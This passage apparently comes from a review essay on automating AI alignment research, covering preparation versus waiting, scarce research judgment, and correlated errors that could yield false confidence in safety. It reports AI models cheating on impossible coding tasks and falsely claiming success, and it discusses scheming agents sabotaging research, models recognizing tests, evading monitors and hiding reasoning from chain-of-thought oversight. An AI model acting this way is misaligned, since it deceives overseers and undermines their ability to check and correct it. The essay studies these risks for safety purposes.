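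One candidate is a contest in which a monitor trains against an attacker that keeps getting better at evading it. In a January 2026 follow-up, *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn wrote that automated testing and monitoring did not yet scale meaningfully with computing power, because people still had to intervene too often. He expected it to become possible in 2026 or 2027 to spend $10 million to $100 million on automated safety work. In *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (May 2026), Apollo Research aims to spend about that much on monitors for coding agents. Simple methods, such as combining the verdicts of several monitors, had already produced clear improvements. But the plan also calls for thousands of agents improving the monitors around the clock, and Apollo described current agents as "far from this vision". The question of how to spend $1 billion therefore had no demonstrated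 answer even for $100 million.

More runs of the same agent may also bring little further improvement. *Does AI speed up research?*, a 2026 essay, compares an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. A contest between monitor and attacker might avoid this limit, because a stronger attacker gives the monitor something new to learn. This would help only if the new attacks resembled what a dangerous model would do.

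### The objection that better models will make this work obsolete

A sufficiently capable model could write its own proposals and build its own pipelines, which would make much of today's preparation wasted effort. Hobbhahn largely agrees, and expects AI systems as good at safety research as top human researchers to supersede almost all of this preparation. He calls this being "bitter-lessoned", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise.

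He replies that the preparation only has to be useful until then. A head start of a few months or years would let each AI system help make its successor safer right away. Its value depends on how fast agents could do the same preparation themselves. If the decisive period lasts 12 months and a pipeline takes three months to build, a company that starts building on the first day loses a quarter of the period. If agents can build the pipeline in two weeks, the company loses about 4%, and the case for building it now is much weaker.

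Experience with scaffolding, the software and instructions that organize an agent's work, mostly supports the objection. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on programming tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough, since it covers fewer scaffolds for the newer models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a similar pattern in machine learning engineering, where a stronger model in a basic coding agent tends to catch up with a weaker model in a specialized setup. The paper tentatively suggests that developers now train into the model what the setup used to supply.

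Some of the benefit remains, however. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general-purpose agent with one designed for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The specialized agent did better even when the general one ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the specialized agent's design only prescribed how to organize and control the work and supplied no new rules or solutions. Rodionov then had a script decide when to restart a game, following a convention already in the general agent's instructions. This recovered part of the difference, so the general agent had apparently not followed the convention reliably.

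Pipelines contain more than scaffolding, and some parts will probably become outdated sooner than others. Instructions for organizing the work are likely to go out of date quickly. Transcripts in which people know where the sabotage is, and records of how earlier models cheated on tests, do not lose their value just because a new model programs better. They would still need updating, since a more capable model may recognize old tests.

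### How much to discount work that AI may redo

Toby Ord gave a general argument for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. People see distant problems poorly, so specific research done decades early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He made exceptions for lasting improvements in people's ability to do the work and for research whose stages must be done in order. Ord was considering risks mostly 25 to 35 years away. His argument is weaker when the surge may be only a year or two off, because researchers can already study systems similar to the ones that will do the work.

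Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a newer version of the argument in February 2026. Their essay *Which questions can't we punt?* is about strategy research, where they expect capacity to grow a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years. Work people do today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or improves the AI labor itself. They would postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence but continue trying to make early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems. Pipelines for the next few models seem to be part of the work they would continue.

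One commenter on the essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case for postponing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a topic as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. Work on the topic today then keeps about half its value. In general, if *p* is the chance that later AI work makes today's unnecessary, then

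expected value now ≈ (1 − *p*) × value without later AI work.

If the value of an extra hour falls in proportion to the hours already spent, people should also scale their total effort on a topic by (1 − *p*), doing half the usual amount at 50% and a tenth at 90%. The commenter thinks it is hard to be more than 90% sure, because outsiders may lack access to the AI tools, people may need the answer early, or AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at conceptual work. Someone defending the essay replied that 90% is quite reachable, at least for work that will eventually be very easy to do.

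The formula leaves out what people gain before the work becomes obsolete, which is what Hobbhahn cares about. A pipeline with a 90% chance of becoming obsolete after a year would provide a full year of use plus, in expectation, about a tenth of the use it would otherwise have provided afterwards.

Commercial work may solve some of the same problems anyway. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is reassured that difficulty in evaluating AI output can slow capabilities research too, which gives companies a strong reason to work on it. Jan Wehner's January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, is less reassuring. He rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas on how much automation would speed them up, and the averages were 5.21 out of 10 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Feedback quality contributed most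 to the difference, averaging about 3.4 for safety and 7.5 for capabilities. Wehner would therefore build safety pipelines and write proposals now. He spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to weights he is unsure of. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that companies will keep deploying AI in higher-stakes settings while people wait for AI to solve alignment.

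### Whether present work adds to later AI work or multiplies it

The value of preparing also depends on how human and AI research combine. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two deliberately simple models. In the additive model, people do some of the research that alignment requires and AI does the rest, so the total is *H* + *A*. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, and the total is *H* × *A*, where *H* is how well people understand the subject.

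Suppose *H* is 10 and *A* will be 100. Raising *H* to 11 increases the additive total from 110 to 111, or about 1%, and the multiplicative total from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10%. The additive percentage shrinks as *A* grows, so present research matters less and less in that model. The multiplicative percentage stays at 10% however large *A* becomes, which implies that people should be learning as much as they can now.

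One participant doubts that people's ability to supervise will limit research for long, and recommends improving oversight methods, such as monitoring and control, so that companies can use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. The participant argues that this would help with every research problem, whereas expertise helps with only one. Another participant objects that nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell whether it has stayed the same, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research. A third finds language models useful only on subjects they almost know already, because they can then spot a convincing wrong answer.

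Prepared pipelines and proposals don't fit either model neatly. A pipeline multiplies the value of a new AI model until the AI can build one itself. After that, it adds very little. A proposal that an agent could have written just as well only saves the agent some time, but the researcher who wrote it may have learned something about the problem that would still help when the results come back.

### Findings that would favor preparing or waiting

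Hobbhahn calls the assumption that present safety work carries over to later systems "load-bearing". Researchers can test it whenever a company releases a model by running last year's pipeline on the new model unchanged. If the pipeline immediately catches more sabotage or finds more flaws, preparation is helping. If researchers have to rebuild it for every model, they would do better to wait and keep only the data.

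They could also ask the new model to build a pipeline from scratch, and measure how long people take to check it. A sound pipeline within two weeks would favor waiting. If the checking took months, it would make sense to do that work before the surge. To test the value of proposals, researchers could run the same agents on the same budget with and without them, and see whether the benefit shrinks from one model to the next. On the $1 billion question, steady gains through several more doublings would favor building now, while an early plateau would favor waiting for a better method.

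Researchers could compare the additive and multiplicative models by having experts and newcomers to a subject direct identical teams of agents. If the experts' teams did much better, and kept doing so as the agents improved, learning a subject now would be among the most valuable ways to prepare.

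## The view that human judgment and institutions will run short

A third group of researchers expects expertise to stay scarce, because agents make experiments easy to run but don't help much in deciding which ones are worth running. They also doubt that a company can expand the teams and procedures behind those decisions as quickly as it can start more agents.

### From a vague concern to a precise question

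In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Demitri Africa argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise, answerable questions (which he calls formalization) and deciding which research directions matter. His team does alignment research and advises on funding it, so it has to guess which parts of the work AI will take over first.

One of his examples is "deceptive alignment", roughly the worry that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Before researchers can test for this, they have to define it precisely enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. If they define it as behaving better when the model believes someone is watching, a model with no hidden aim might fail the test because it is more careful in formal settings. If they instead count statements that the model knows to be false, a model that deceives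 people by leaving things out would pass. Agents could quickly build a benchmark for either definition, but choosing between them requires understanding what people were worried about.

Africa expects a research task to be easy to automate if it is well specified, its output takes little effort to check, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful, and it doesn't require much combining of different fields. Running a specified experiment meets most of these conditions, while formalization meets few. In March 2026 he predicted that AI would almost fully automate specified technical work for most alignment tasks within 6 to 12 months. For formalization he expected perhaps a twofold improvement, with AI suggesting 20 versions of a question and a person choosing among them, but no larger change within 18 months.

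The first prediction looks somewhat early. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October. However, those were not specifically alignment tasks, and the prediction's 12 months run until March 2027. Africa's evidence for the second is that three of his team's five agendas explicitly lack the right precise questions. He calls the quantitative evidence thin and asks whether anyone has a good benchmark.

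Later tests of research taste fit the distinction he draws. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts once the problem was set. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading political scientist had. Political science is very different from alignment, but its researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

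### Whom to fund and hire

Good judgment about which projects to run matters more when a team can run more of them. Suppose a research lead's team can run 20 projects a year, and better choices would raise the share worth doing from 20% to 30%. That would add two useful projects a year. If AI agents let the team run 200 projects a year, the same improvement in judgment would add 20.

Africa therefore recommends that teams stop hiring and funding people mainly to implement experiments that others have specified. He would invest heavily in senior researchers with good taste and in tools that let them direct many agents. He also sees a role for people who are unusually good at working with AI models, and possibly for people with management experience. For grants, he favors formalization and open-ended technical work, such as designing a new kind of evaluation.

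He would treat theory somewhat differently, because even well-specified mathematical work may take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than the equivalent machine learning experiments. A funder of theoretical work should therefore expect to need human researchers for longer. He also thinks the right mathematicians could become much more productive with AI help.

Africa advises hiring many people with good taste, but with low confidence. One difficulty is that researchers probably acquire much of their taste by running experiments and seeing which ones fail. If funders stopped paying for implementation altogether, fewer people would get that experience. This would matter a good deal if the surge were five years away, but little if it were one year away, because a beginner could not become a senior researcher in a year anyway.

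### Institutions and the short window

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the broader argument that structural barriers are a more important bottleneck than intelligence, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research, which holds that the capability of AI systems limits the productivity of alignment research, so productivity will rise along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred from this view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

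The disagreement affects how much a company loses by waiting. If the big version is right, the models that create the danger will also do the research, and a company can leave most of the work until they exist. If institutions are the constraint, the critical period could begin before the company can use it. A company that spent four months agreeing on priorities, allocating computers and appointing people to judge the results would use up two-thirds of a 6-month period. More capable agents would do little to shorten a delay caused by disagreements among managers.

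Africa provides some second-hand evidence about such barriers. He reports that Anthropic attributed its remaining difficulties with automation to agents having too little context and too few tools. Staff responded by writing more of their knowledge into shared documents, handing as much of their work as possible to Claude, and reporting the limits they hit to the teams that train the models. This supports the claim that intelligence is not the only obstacle. But shared documents take little effort to produce, and Africa infers from the diagnosis that Anthropic can still make easy gains. Some structural barriers may therefore be quick to remove once people look for them.

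Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so they may overstate AI's ability. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their first open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

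That result shows a gap, but a single round of evaluations can't show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with better models and scaffolds, which should settle that question.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating bottlenecks as fixed. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how testing could become faster and still serve its purpose. A company preparing for a surge could ask the same about its own approvals and reviews, preferably before thousands of agents are waiting for them.

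### Which work will arrive with better models

Even a company with plenty of good judgment would have to decide where to apply it. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests dividing alignment work according to what it would take to automate it:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what researchers are aiming for.
- **Conceptual research** improves that idea, including how to achieve the aim and how to measure progress.
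- **Direct work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Designing benchmarks and metrics counts as conceptual research here. Today the people who run the experiments usually do this as well, and Cotton-Barratt says it is often the hardest part of their work. But he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research first. The August experiment on ten alignment failures came close to what he describes, since people selected the benchmarks and agents did nearly everything afterwards.

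Companies are already working hard to automate capabilities research, which takes much the same skills as empirical alignment research, so Cotton-Barratt sees little reason for people concerned with safety to speed this up. He would rather they did complementary work, above all specifying better what the agents should measure and improve. Anthropic's researchers reach a similar conclusion from their experiments. However, Cotton-Barratt also classifies conceptual research as having no verifiable signal of progress, which suggests that writing this specification is harder. An agent that can tell whether its method raised a score has no comparable way to tell whether it chose the right score.

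A poorly chosen metric could do more harm than having none. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may become better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. Suppose a careful training process produces an honest model that scores 80 on an alignment test, and agents then find a process that produces a model that scores 95 because it has learned to recognize the test. A company that chose models by score would replace the honest model with the second one.

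Cotton-Barratt thinks people should probably try to speed up the automation of conceptual research, although the same abilities could help with dangerous technologies. People could collect training data, build scaffolds that get more out of current models, or design benchmarks of conceptual ability. Even a good idea for a benchmark would help, because AI researchers could build one from it later. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns against waiting for commercial work to supply better methods of evaluating research, because these methods could come too late, when AI is already speeding up its own development.

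Cotton-Barratt thinks the problem would be more or less solved if AI could do conceptual alignment research well, because the same system could prepare the other kinds of work and judge how much confidence to place in them. Direct work could in principle also produce a safe system. In its most ambitious form, a model that already cared about being aligned would reflect on its own training updates and help choose them. But people would find it hard to be sure that the model cared enough at the start, and they would face the same doubt with each new generation.

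### Why more researchers may not finish sooner

Adding more good researchers, human or artificial, may not overcome a shortage of judgment. Historically, skilled newcomers with their own vision of how to solve alignment have tended to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. Assistants and colleagues can help a leading researcher move faster, perhaps by a factor of two, but four leading researchers don't finish in a quarter of the time one would take.

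A simple model shows why. Suppose every line of research would eventually succeed, but each takes between 20 and 40 years, with all lengths equally likely. If *n* researchers each follow a separate line, the expected time until the first success is

20 + 20 / (*n* + 1) years.

One researcher would take 30 years on average, four would take 24, and nine would take 22. Going from one researcher to four saves 20% of the time, compared with 75% if they could divide a single project among them. Adding more researchers can't bring the total below 20 years.

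AI agents might escape this limit in two ways. They could make each line of research faster, which would shorten the 20 years. Copies of one model might also combine their efforts more easily than people do, since they start with the same intuitions and can share everything they write. But copies with the same intuitions may all overlook the same approach, so a company with thousands of AI researchers could have, in effect, only one or two opinions about how to solve the problem.

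### The reply that many attempts can replace taste

Wen and colleagues point out that if people judge research directions only by their final results, it is debatable whether agents need taste or just diversity. In weak-to-strong supervision, for instance, modeling the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct sounds elegant, but in practice it may do worse than simply training the student on its own answers. Anthropic adds that agents running many cheap experiments might even succeed in directions that a researcher with excellent taste would have given up on.

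When attempts are cheap, agents can make up for a lack of research taste by trying more directions. Suppose 1% of the directions an agent might try would work, and a researcher with good taste could raise this to 10%. For a 95% chance that at least one works, the agents would need to try about 300 unselected directions or 29 selected ones. The August agents used roughly $6 of model time per attempt, so the 270 additional attempts would cost less than $2,000, about the cost of 12 hours of a researcher's time in that study. If each attempt required a $100,000 training run, the additional attempts would cost $27 million.

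Brute force also depends on an accurate test. Let *p* be the share of directions that really work and *f* the chance that a useless one looks successful. If the test recognizes every direction that works, then

share of apparent successes that are real = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *f* is 5%, about 17% of the apparent successes are real if *p* is 1%, and about 69% are real if *p* is 10%. More attempts produce more real and false successes but don't change these percentages. Taste would therefore still save a great deal of checking, even if attempts were free.

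The experiments partly support the reply. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better on the benchmarked failures when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. In the weak-to-strong experiment, however, people supplied some of the diversity, and agents without different starting points soon settled on similar ideas.

None of this helps agents choose which question to ask. A researcher who tries 300 methods against one definition of deception can compare their scores, but there is no common score for comparing 20 definitions. Africa's argument is strongest for choices like this, where there is no agreed result to judge by.

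Africa is not certain that people will keep their advantage even in taste. He writes that taste might be a product of ordinary reasoning and search, and that what feels like an intuitive leap may be "actually quite searchable". New ways to check alignment claims could also reduce people's advantage. For example, a tool might quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed definition. Researchers could then discard the definitions whose predictions fail, and agents could try many more of them than a person would have time to consider. Africa also notes that some of the people most optimistic about automation never claimed that AI would make strategic judgments well. They thought such judgments would be unnecessary, because several independent lines of ordinary evidence might be enough to establish that a model is safe.

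## The view that more AI research could produce false confidence in safety

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a large program of AI-run research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it was safe. Several lines of evidence can establish that a model is safe only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, think such a program could break this condition without anyone noticing.

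The researcher John Wentworth had already raised a similar worry. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses his argument that disaster is most likely to come from AI "slop", work that looks good but is wrong, rather than from AI systems that plot against people.

### From research results to a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan much like the one Leike proposed in 2022, in which each AI agent helps align a more capable successor. At each step, the research must produce a safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that agent, which then helps assess its successor.

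Companies already write documents like this. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview goes through several ways the model could contribute to serious harm and ends with an overall assessment of the risk.

The plan fails if the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, although people would then at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. Their argument concerns agents that sabotage nothing:

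1. The program needs an assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the models with an estimated risk of 1% really are dangerous.
2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the real model, and how to combine results that may share the same weaknesses.
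3. Agents that learn these tasks from flawed human judgment will make errors, and human reviewers with the same flaws are unlikely to catch them.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, an error could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds it.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and training them on human approval cannot ensure this.

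A recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports the second premise. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the AI behaviors behind it. Most of today's alignment tests do not check for these behaviors, and even tests that did would probably have missed them because testing takes so much skilled labor. Good scores on those tests would therefore have been little evidence about the risk of this incident. But the paper recommends more automated testing, which is also an argument for using AI labor.

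For the fourth premise, Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with physics. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. An 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. Physicists had judged badly, but they could be wrong for decades without serious consequences.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

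Most of this argument also applies to human research, so Bowkis and colleagues give five further reasons to think that AI research would be worse.

One possible source of false confidence is optimization pressure. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that survive are the ones judges overlook. Suppose a reviewer would catch eight of the ten mistakes in a person's paper. If training removed exactly those eight from an agent's paper, the reviewer would catch neither of the remaining two, but both papers would contain two mistakes after review. Optimization pressure is therefore most harmful if it also teaches agents to make weak work persuasive, or if reviewers assume that a paper with no visible mistakes has none.

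Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. That is easy to fix once somebody notices, but models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways a reviewer would not think to check.

Human colleagues share biases, but copies of one model also share weights, training data and training methods, which makes them likely to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce far more research, which leaves more errors to find, more hidden connections between papers and less time to read each one. A method for aligning superintelligence might even depend on concepts that people cannot understand, in which case they could not find its errors.

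This last problem may not arise early in a surge, and reviewers can learn to look for strange mistakes. Correlation is harder to deal with because adding agents of the same kind does not reduce it. People invented the performance gap recovered, the metric that agents then tried to raise. If agents began to invent their own metrics, correlation would become more serious, because a flaw in a metric would affect every later project that optimized it.

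Agents already make many serious errors on difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates don't measure how often errors escape review, and people can catch many such errors fairly easily today.

### How ten favorable papers can mislead

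Bowkis and colleagues consider an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. The papers might all assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that idea were wrong, all ten papers could be misleading even if every experiment was sound.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the odds that the new model is dangerous start at 50%. Each paper is certain to be favorable if the model is safe, and half as likely to be favorable if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, a dangerous model gets ten favorable papers with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is

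(1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false, and that the papers would then be favorable regardless. A dangerous model gets ten favorable papers with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1024, or about 0.201. The remaining risk is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

A company that treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, and more papers of the same kind would hardly help.

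| Favorable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk with a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the same ten papers would leave a risk of about 5%. In this example, unanimous results are also a warning, because ten favorable papers raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

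Actual safety assessments also rest several conclusions on the same claims. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) describes an Anthropic report that covers eight ways a model might commit sabotage and includes four general claims that weigh against all of them. If one of the general claims were false, Anthropic might have to raise its risk estimates for all eight.

Researchers also learn a lot about current models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This works only if training has not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against this text in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. OpenAI had similar accidents, and its *Investigating the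 consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed that account and judged that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern. The chain of thought may well have remained informative in these models, but an ordinary engineering mistake put many pieces of evidence in doubt at once.

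### Whether people would simply trust AI research less

In a forum discussion of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one participant expects people to discount AI-generated research because they know it contains errors. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. People would stay close to their existing beliefs and rarely become falsely confident, so the main loss would be productivity.

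This is plausible for individual papers, but a fixed discount fails as the number of papers grows. In the example above, the ten papers together should count for about as much as 2.3 independent ones, and so should a hundred. A reader who counted each paper as a tenth of an independent one would be too cautious after ten papers, estimating a 33% risk, and far too confident after a hundred, estimating 0.1%. Readers would instead have to limit the total weight of all papers that share an assumption, which requires knowing which papers share it.

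Another participant has built prototypes of an interface that lists the assumptions and datasets that research projects share, but has not yet found a version useful enough to adopt. Some assumptions are so widely accepted that nobody would think to list them. A third participant cites the models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008 as an example. Analysts had estimated the correlations between the loans from years in which house prices only rose, so each model fit its data, but the combined position was still disastrous.

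### Claims that are unsafe to test

A bank eventually finds out when its models are wrong, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to discover their mistakes. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the Bowkis paper, explains why in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Feedback can be direct, safe or somewhere in between. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but could kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

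Capabilities researchers can often get feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but a company can use it to train a model and see whether benchmark scores improve. Even a document about company culture eventually has some effect on profit. If these attempts fail, the company mostly loses money. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct its training. Griffin calls tasks that cannot be safely tested "unsafe to verify". He warns that if this difference in feedback persists as AI improves itself, automated alignment research could fail to solve a problem that was solvable in principle.

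*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as a problem of proving absence. Researchers have to show that unacceptable failures will not happen, and they cannot test a system until it fails. Passing many tests gives only a weak guarantee that such failures will not happen. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it recognizes a test.

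Independent checks would reduce the number of errors that papers share, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, but such checks are probably uncommon.

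### What experiments leave for people to justify

*Automation collapse*, an earlier essay also from the UK institute, argues that people would still have to do the hardest part of the work if they tested the products of AI research instead of reviewing the research itself. Under this approach, an agent would invent a new way to train safe models, and people would check only how the resulting models perform.

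Suppose an agent's new method produces a model that passes every test. People still need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed. They could study the method and work out why it should produce safe models, but then they would still be reviewing the agent's research. Or they could trust the whole arrangement of agent, training environment and tests to catch any unsafe model. But people designed that arrangement, and the agent only filled in the details. It is in effect a human-written alignment method that needs the same justification as any other, which is the collapse the title refers to.

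A commenter's simpler version is that people can learn about a process by examining its design or by running it and observing the results. Either way, they need an argument that links what they see to safety, and more automation tends to make that argument harder to construct.

The essay accepts that automation could still make progress much faster, but recommends writing the safety argument before launching the program, while there is still time to find gaps in the argument. It also suggests checking whether a less automated arrangement would work. For example, researchers could train an attacker model to rewrite existing transcripts until a second model behaves badly, instead of letting an agent freely design situations that tempt a model to misbehave. This is easier to analyze and secure, and might work with weaker models, so researchers could start sooner.

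### Judging the work and judging its source

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contains the most developed reply, although it appeared a year before the Bowkis paper. Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can check its claims or consider the authors' reputation and the peer review, and most people do some of both. A detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi believes it partly because an ordinary suspect could not have invented it, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

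If people cannot check everything an agent writes, they can study the agent itself. They might train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still grade, and use the results as evidence of how well it would do on problems they cannot grade. They could also examine its internal activity for signs of deception. Scheming agents could distort this evidence, so Carlsmith considers detecting and preventing scheming especially important.

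He also thinks people evaluate some kinds of research better than others. Evaluation is easiest when the goal is to improve a number. People also have a good record of evaluating what he calls normal science, in which experiments or mathematics constrain the answers, and he puts much of alignment research in this category. Their record is weaker for conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, where they can only think and argue.

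Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first and then use that work to improve people's judgment of the rest of the research. In one of his proposed experiments, developers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, and physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the AI's help. In another, researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers who missed them can find them with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as top alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot check.

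### Where the reply holds

The reply is strongest for well-understood failures. Chen and colleagues argue that it applies to their own study, because benchmarks rather than open-ended human judgment determined whether a fix worked. But a safety assessment also requires someone to decide what a reduction in deception on those benchmarks implies about a more capable model in real use.

Normal science also involves more judgment than it may appear to. In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a commenter describes looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemicals and finding two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. According to the commenter, one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replies that once an AI proposes such an explanation, people can probably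 test it.

The commenter answers that people can check a flaw an AI points out, but not its claim that a paper has no flaws. Carlsmith compares this to asking an AI for a better model architecture, where people can test its suggestions without knowing whether it has missed a better one. The comparison works for research where one good idea is enough. A developer who misses a better architecture loses some progress, while one missed flaw in a safety assessment could lead to disaster. The commenter's objection seems strongest for safety assessments, because they depend heavily on claims that nothing important is missing.

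Carlsmith accepts that assessing safety is partly conceptual, because people have to combine many kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate. Bowkis and colleagues also see this as the difficult part. They and Carlsmith differ mainly in how much they expect automated experiments to improve that judgment before a company has to rely on it.

A participant in the discussion of the Bowkis paper who works on testing physical AI systems suggests measuring coverage, meaning how many of the relevant situations the tests included and whether the model behaved well in them. This might make the remaining task smaller by replacing part of an overall judgment with a measurement. People would still have to judge whether a test was relevant to alignment and whether two results shared a false assumption.

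### Teaching agents to do what people cannot grade

Bowkis and colleagues examine two possible remedies. The first is generalization, in which developers train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they cannot. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design better ones. It could learn a lot about model behavior this way, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it learns to predict the results of bad tests. As with weak-to-strong methods, researchers cannot measure how well the skill carries over to tasks they cannot grade. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts generalization or a better way to grade.

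The second remedy, scalable oversight, aims to provide that better grading by using AI to help people judge. Most versions divide a hard question into parts that people can judge. In debate, two AI systems argue about a claim, and the judge may have to settle only one disputed step. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Scalable oversight is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

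Combining the answers is a separate problem. In a deductive argument, the conclusion follows if every step is correct. A safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another, and there is no good existing method for combining them. People could judge all ten papers in the earlier example correctly and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 17%. Comparing the papers in pairs might not reveal the dependence. For example, two papers might each have an even chance of being wrong, while a third is wrong exactly when one but not both of them is. Any two of these papers look independent, yet knowing whether two are wrong is enough to work out whether the third is.

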